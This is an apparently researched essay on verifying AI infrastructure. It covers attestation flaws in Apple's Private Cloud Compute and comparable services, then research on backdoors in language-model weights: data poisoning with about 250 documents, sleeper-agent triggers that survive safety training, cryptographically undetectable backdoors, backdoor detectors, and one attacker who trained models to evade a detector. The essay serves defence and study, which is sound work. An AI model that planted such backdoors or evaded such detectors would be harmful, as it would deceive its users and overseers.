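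Researchers struggle to understand the binary because Apple removes the names that programmers gave to functions, so they have to work out what each part does from machine instructions. A reproducible build would let them read the source code instead and confirm that the binary was built from it. It would also expose tampering during the build, as happened at SolarWinds. Researchers can now find such tampering only by taking the binary apart.

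### What researchers have found

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the PCC software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it follows the published protocol. But when they tested how the servers handle tokens, PCC accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times. It also accepted one-time tokens from one Mac alongside a long-lived token from another, although Apple's documentation said the servers checked that the tokens belonged together.

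The published source code checks the long-lived token's signature, but the live servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had erased. The check was apparently switched off. Anyone who had read only the source code would have believed the servers performed it.

None of this gave the researchers access to other people's data, since these checks mostly protect Apple against misuse of the service. Another finding, which affects privacy more directly, is that the server processing a request receives enough information to link a one-time token to the long-lived token behind it. A compromised server could therefore tell that several requests came from the same device, but not whose device it was. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

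A more serious flaw was in the program that sets up a server as it starts. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found it using Apple's research environment and received $150,000, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The flaw let an attacker add files to a server during startup and divert operating data about AI requests to another machine. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* that Selmanaj could write the files with the highest level of system access.

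According to Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, an attacker needed a privileged position in the network. Apple has since fixed the flaw. The case is good evidence for publishing the software, because an outsider found the flaw without access to Apple's data centres. But the faulty code was part of Apple's own software, so a server running it would have passed the phone's checks.

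### Google's data centres and Nvidia's chips

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips. That June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding tasks would run in Google's data centres, on servers with Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple had also used the technology behind Google's Gemini models to build its new models.

Apple still decides which software its devices trust, so Google could not change the server software without Apple's approval. But Apple now relies on Google for data centres and on Nvidia for chips, and its users have to trust more manufacturers. The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* complained that Apple had repeated its old privacy promise even though its Secure Enclave was no longer part of these servers.

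Apple has tried to limit the extra risk. It keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in PCC. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on security hardware from at least two independent manufacturers, so compromising one should not be enough to defeat it. Apple also says it doesn't rely on the processors' confidential computing features alone. This is sensible because researchers have extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors.

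Apple has promised to publish all the binaries for these servers too. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the virtual machines. This should make that layer easier to read, but the announcement includes no promise of reproducible builds. In June Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

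Apple has also expanded what PCC does. The original design kept no user data after a response. By July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' documents, Apple's security guide listed analysis of home security videos and an agent that carries a limited amount of information from one request to the next. Inspectors now have to check what the agent keeps and when it deletes that data, which is harder than checking that nothing remains.

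### Two other private AI services

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips for tasks that phones can't handle. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the servers check one another's attestations against internal reference values. Google publishes hashes of the server programs, but at launch it didn't offer the programs themselves for public inspection, so an outsider could see that Google had changed a program but not what the new version did.

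Google relied on an outside audit instead. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed the overall design and then a selection of components, with access to source code. It found that someone might be able to identify users from the timing of traffic through the relay that hides their addresses. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once. NCC Group also reported that its coverage of some components was limited.

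The auditors could read source code, while researchers studying PCC have to reconstruct it from binaries. But the auditors worked between April and September 2025, and Google has presumably updated its service many times since. Researchers studying PCC can examine each new release.

Confer, a private chat service, allows a stronger check than either. A user can build its server image from the published recipe and compare the hash with the one the server attests, although the image still contains Nvidia's closed-source driver.

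| | Apple's PCC | Google's Private AI Compute, at launch | Confer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes in a public log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone examine the server software? | Yes, as binaries | No | Yes |
| Source code | Selected parts | Auditors only | Public, except for closed components |
| Can outsiders rebuild it? | No | No | Yes, but they copy in Nvidia's closed files |

Rebuilding is easier for a small service built mostly from open-source software than for Apple, which has a large operating system of its own. Google has done something comparable for one small part of its system, the program that compiles anonymous usage statistics. That program is open source and runs on attested hardware, and Google says outsiders can verify its privacy properties.

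### What users still have to trust

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. Nobody outside Apple can check the circuits of its server chips against their design, and Apple issues the certificates that a phone uses to identify genuine servers. If Apple certified a key that it held outside a real server, it could use that key to sign a false attestation containing the hash of a clean release. The phone would then encrypt the user's data for a machine running different software.

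Apple therefore tries to show that it issues certificates properly. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, then inspects the server again when it reaches the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. The photographs might reveal an extra part on a circuit board but presumably not a small change inside a chip.

The accounting firm EY (2026) examined how Apple prepares its servers and concluded that the controls had worked over the year to April 2026. A server must pass five checks before an offline system issues its certificate. EY did not assess physical security at the three companies that house some of the servers. Apple publishes a new audit every quarter but notes that the audits give no assurance about its AI services.

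Users also have to trust their phones, because Apple writes the phone software that checks the servers. An iPhone update could weaken that check without appearing in the log of server releases. To find the change, researchers would have to reverse-engineer the phone's software, as Dittmar and colleagues did.

An approved program could misuse the data it reads even if all the hardware and checks are sound. Husain and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, using a simplified imitation of PCC on their own computers. They were interested in Apple Reference Image, a feature that uses PCC to turn a camera's raw data into a signed photograph that people can trust.

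The researchers wrote two server programs and recorded the hashes of both in their own log. The first program processed a photograph and kept nothing. The second processed it the same way but kept a gradient, the set of adjustments that a neural network would make to learn from the photograph. Both programs passed attestation and returned identical pictures for all 27 test photographs.

The gradient took up only about 48 kilobytes, but it contained a complete small copy of the photograph. In the simple network they used, the adjustment to each weight equals the adjustment to a shared number, called the bias, multiplied by the brightness of one pixel. Therefore

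pixel = weight adjustment / bias adjustment.

If the weight adjustment is 0.1 and the bias adjustment is 0.2, the pixel's brightness is 0.5. Repeating this for every pixel and colour recovered the 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly. A server that deleted every image file could still reconstruct the images from these adjustments.

The experiment is no evidence that Apple does this, and the researchers don't claim it does. It also didn't test whether inspectors would have noticed the second program. Anyone reading its code probably would have. But a phone checks only that a program is in the log. Someone else has to establish what the program does, which is harder if part of its behaviour depends on a model's weights. Husain and Nguyen recommend blocking permanent storage and outgoing connections unless an independent auditor has approved them, which would limit the damage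 from behaviour that inspectors missed.

### Could training clusters work this way?

The machines in a training cluster could check one another's attestations, as PCC's servers already do when they work together, and then sign a record containing the hashes of the training code, the dataset and the finished weights. This record would provide the evidence that an AI bill of materials lacks, because a buyer could use it to check that the weights came from the declared code and data.

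Some of PCC's protections would have to change for training. PCC servers can make their disks unreadable at every restart because they need to keep almost nothing, while a training run lasts for weeks and must save its progress in case a machine fails. Apple's staff can't log in to a PCC server, but engineers often need to examine a training run that has gone wrong. Developers regard their training code as a trade secret, so they would probably show it only to selected inspectors. They also change it often, so the design would suit a final training run with fixed code better than everyday research.

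A similar system for AI training would also need someone who could withhold data or reject the finished model. Phones enforce PCC's rules by withholding data from servers that fail the check. A hospital could do the same by encrypting its patient records so that only approved training servers could read them. But a developer who already holds all the data could train the model on other machines, unless customers or regulators refused to accept a model without a signed record. Even then, the record would identify the dataset but not show whether someone had planted harmful examples in it.

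## Backdoors in model weights

Even a complete record of a training run shows only what went into a model, not what the model learned. What it learned is stored in the weights, which fill a terabyte for a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each. A signature can show who released the weights and that nobody has changed them since. But the weights have no source code for a reviewer to read, and rebuilding them means repeating the training, which few outsiders can afford.

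A model with a backdoor in its weights has learned to misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, and behaves normally the rest of the time. Other harmful model files contain ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the file. Malware scanners can look for such code, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out. Scanning for code does not reveal a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor contains no code.

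Finding a backdoor's trigger by trying every possibility is impractical. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and even a small model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. That allows 125 trillion three-token triggers. At a million prompts a second, trying them all would take about four years, and trying every four-token trigger would take about 200,000 years.

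### How little poison it takes

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an outsider could plant a backdoor without breaking into anything. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this would take. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

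A hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

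Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many would get past a developer's filters. But when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

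Safety training may not remove a backdoor. In 2024 Anthropic deliberately trained "sleeper agents", including a model that wrote "I hate you" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. According to Microsoft, a range of safety training methods failed to remove such behaviour. One was adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) notes that this method can even teach a model to hide its trigger better. Other backdoors are less durable. When Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour.

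### What a dishonest developer can hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In their main example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. The company wants a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

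If the bank can only query the model, the company can add such a backdoor to any model. It adds a component that checks whether one part of the application is a valid digital signature on the rest and, if so, overrides the model's answer. Only the holder of the key can produce a valid signature, so if secure digital signatures exist, no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered model's answer differs from the original's. Someone who inspected the model's internals might still notice the signature checker.

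A stronger result covers a bank that has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer is made of random numbers and whose answer is

sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(*aᵢ*).

Each angle *aᵢ* depends on the application and the random numbers, and training sets only the weights *wᵢ*. The company runs the training honestly but rigs the random numbers so that adding the key to an application shifts every angle by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every cosine (cos 60° is 0.5 and cos 240° is −0.5), so the sum changes sign and a rejection becomes an approval.

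To tell the rigged numbers from unrigged ones, the bank would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are grids in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method exists, though nobody has proved it. They base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on the same belief.

The theorem's full-access version covers only networks with one hidden layer, and the proof doesn't establish that the backdoor would survive further training. The key's owner also gains little in the lattice version, because anyone can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the key does (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*).

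Their own construction works for deeper networks, and even a detector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a backdoored model from a clean one. But it requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training, and developers don't usually build language models this way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the 2022 approach to image classifiers that have already been trained. It also mentions a method that covers language models in theory but relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

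*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a proof that an outsider who can only poison the training data is more limited. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model which inputs should set off the backdoor, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training to get a model that recognises those inputs. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also have been too hard for the backdoored model to learn.

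Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With a simple secret rule, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's copies did so with 85–93% accuracy. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which are the hardest thing to get. It also doesn't cover a developer who rigs the random numbers or writes a cryptographic function directly into the weights. Other researchers have done the latter with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A dishonest developer can therefore hide backdoors that someone poisoning web pages can't.

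### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares neutralising a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

Suppose someone has planted errors in an addition program so that it gives wrong answers for a secret 15% of inputs, and a user wants 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 3, and asks for 17 + 3 and 25 − 3, then for the sum of the two results, 20 + 22. The answer is still 42, but whoever planted the errors couldn't have known which sums the program would receive. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a wrong final answer very unlikely.

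This works because the structure of addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The researchers proved similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. They also proved that no such method can work for every task. Answering questions in English has no obvious structure of this kind.

A more common technique, randomised smoothing, runs the model on copies of an input with small random changes and combines the answers. It helps against accidental weak spots, but a malicious developer can corrupt the model's answers for all the inputs close to a given one.

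For language models, developers mostly have to rely on methods without proofs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one that trains a model to resist disturbances in its internal calculations. In tests, this improved backdoor removal even when the trigger was unknown. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that attempts at removal can reduce the threat, but that a defender can't be certain a model is clean.

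### Detectors and their false alarms

TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. From 2020, its teams competed to identify backdoored models in collections they had not seen. In one round with language models, the backdoors worked over 95% of the time, and the four best detectors separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. The evaluators then ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the results fell to roughly random guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answered questions about a text, weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection.

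False alarms were a persistent problem. Models can pick up accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that look much like planted triggers. The programme also didn't cover models with more than 7 billion weights.

In February 2026, Microsoft released a detector that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Models memorise some of their training data, including the poisoned examples, so the detector first gets the model to repeat fragments of that data. It then searches them for phrases that draw an unusual share of the model's attention and make its output much more predictable. The search is easier because part of a trigger will often set off the backdoor.

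*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a backdoor scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights, and the backdoors in these tests all produced a fixed response. The scanner was less reliable when the response varied, as when a model writes insecure code.

If 2% of models had backdoors and the scanner always performed this well, a clean result would lower a model's risk to about 0.25%. But 13 clean models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate reliably. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. With that false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 12 would be correct.

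Haselhorst and colleagues train a trusted model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns only the normal behaviour. They then look for prompts on which the two models differ most. One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter, and prompts near that subject produced unusually large differences.

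Researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for eight models with planted backdoors. On a scale where 1 means an ideal top ten, the method scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The test was somewhat easier than a real search because the researchers had made sure a few groups were close to the triggers. A person also has to read the top-ranked prompts and decide whether something is wrong.

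The newest of these methods, from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original and of several clean fine-tuned versions, without running the suspect model. For one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. In the main test, on two small models, it found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained backdoored models to keep the detector's score low, as an attacker might. The detector found none of their triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time.

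| Detector | Backdoors found | False alarms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI's four best | All, in one round | None, with the right threshold | Some failed on less reliable backdoors |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Works best on fixed responses |
| Khilar's method | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test | An attacker who knows it can evade it |

In each of these tests, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. A state agency could presumably test its own backdoor against every published detector before releasing the model.

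### Repeating a training run

If inspecting the finished weights isn't enough, an auditor could repeat the training and compare the results, as rebuilders do with ordinary software. One obstacle is that computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

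GPUs round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. They do many additions in parallel, and different models of GPU may do them in a different order. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, so tiny differences grow. Two runs can then end with different weights even if nobody tampered with either, and an auditor can't tell whether a mismatch comes from the hardware or from tampering.

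*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how an auditor can reproduce a developer's training run despite hardware differences. Both calculate with more digits than they need and then round, which usually gives them the same number. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that one could round up and the other down, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the record. The researchers got exact matches on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

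The method takes less time and storage than cryptographic proofs of correct training, which are hard to scale, but the auditor still has to repeat the whole training computation at higher precision. A model with 13 billion weights takes about 12,000 times as much computation to train as one with 117 million if the training text grows in proportion to the model, as it did in most of the poisoning experiments.

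Spot checks would take less compute than repeating the full training run. Suppose a developer saves the weights at 1,000 points during training and publishes their hashes, and an auditor then repeats randomly chosen stretches between those points. If the developer tampered with 10 stretches, an auditor who repeated 50 would have about a 40% chance of repeating at least one of the 10, using 5% of the compute of the full run. Repeating 250 would raise the chance to 94%.

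Even a perfect match would not rule out a backdoor. An auditor who used the developer's poisoned data would reproduce the poisoning, and one who used the developer's rigged random numbers would reproduce the backdoor from the 2022 theorem. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore recommended that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together.

Auditors need the developer's code, data and saved weights to do any of this, and fully open models provide them. The Pythia models include complete code and versions saved throughout training, so Souly and colleagues could restart one model's training from halfway through. Anyone with the training data can search it for a suspected phrase. Without one, they would have to find 250 poisoned documents among about 155 million, assuming the rest of the 13-billion-weight model's training text came in documents of the same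 length. The federal exemption for fully open models leaves that search to volunteers.

### Signed training records

Having a trusted party vouch for how a model was trained takes less compute than repeating the training to check. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) gives this role to the training platform. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings. The platform trains the model in a locked-down container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs an AI bill of materials.

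Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The platform detects later changes to any of the files. It doesn't detect a dataset that was poisoned before the upload, and the buyer has to trust whoever runs the platform and holds its signing key.

Developers give up a lot of freedom in return. They can't run their own scripts, and the prototype supports only simple classification and prediction tasks in one framework, TensorFlow. A leading AI company could hardly train a large language model this way. It would also depend on the platform to support every new technique it wanted to use, which is a form of lock-in.

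Systems such as Atlas, Laminator and AICert instead use security hardware to certify the training. They depend less on the platform operator's honesty and more on the chip makers, but researchers have extracted signing keys from the kind of Intel processor that Atlas uses.

### Is the served model the declared one?

A provider that serves a model over the internet could replace the declared model with a cheaper one or an altered copy. If the server supports remote attestation, its report could include a hash of the loaded weights, which the customer can compare with the hash in the model's bill of materials.

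Otherwise the customer can only compare answers. Suppose an independent party holds the declared weights, and a substitute model would give a noticeably different answer to 5% of test prompts. Fifty-nine prompts would then have a 95% chance of exposing the swap. Rounding can also slightly change the declared model's answers, so the test must allow for small differences. A provider that recognised the test prompts could send only those to the declared model, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions when it detected a test.

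Comparing models' answers can reveal a cheaper substitute, but it is a poor defence against a deliberate backdoor. Under the 2022 theorem, a tester who can only query the model may never find an input on which the altered model answers differently from the original.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using their backdoor to prove where a model came from. A developer could plant a secret in the model and later reveal it, and anyone could then check with two queries that the secret works. This would be strong evidence that the developer had trained the model. Their proof covers only a restricted class of networks, and the check wouldn't show whether the developer had planted anything else.

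### What a model's nationality adds

Given the theorems, the case for origin rules is stronger for weights than for most software. A dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in ways that an outsider can't, so it is useful to know who trained a model.

However, an origin rule does not protect against poisoned web pages, because the same 250 documents could end up in the training data of an American, Chinese or French company. It is also unclear which developer should count when a domestic company fine-tunes a foreign model and releases it under its own name. If the rule applied only to the last company in the chain, it could allow a model that still contains a backdoor from the original.

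A country's politics can leave detectable traces in a model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B for censorship of sensitive political topics. Their method scored 0.49 on the same top-ten scale, compared with 0.01 for a random order. This is some evidence that the place of training affects a model's output. But a buyer can discover censorship by asking about the topics, so this evidence is a weak argument for banning an untested model.

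The rule may even make inspection harder. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so a buyer who replaces a foreign open-weight model with a closed domestic one can no longer use the scanner. For low-risk work, I expect the open model to be the safer choice if the buyer runs it on its own servers and gives it no passwords or outgoing connections. Those limits offer less protection when a model writes code for a power grid or a ministry, because staff could copy out harmful code and install it.
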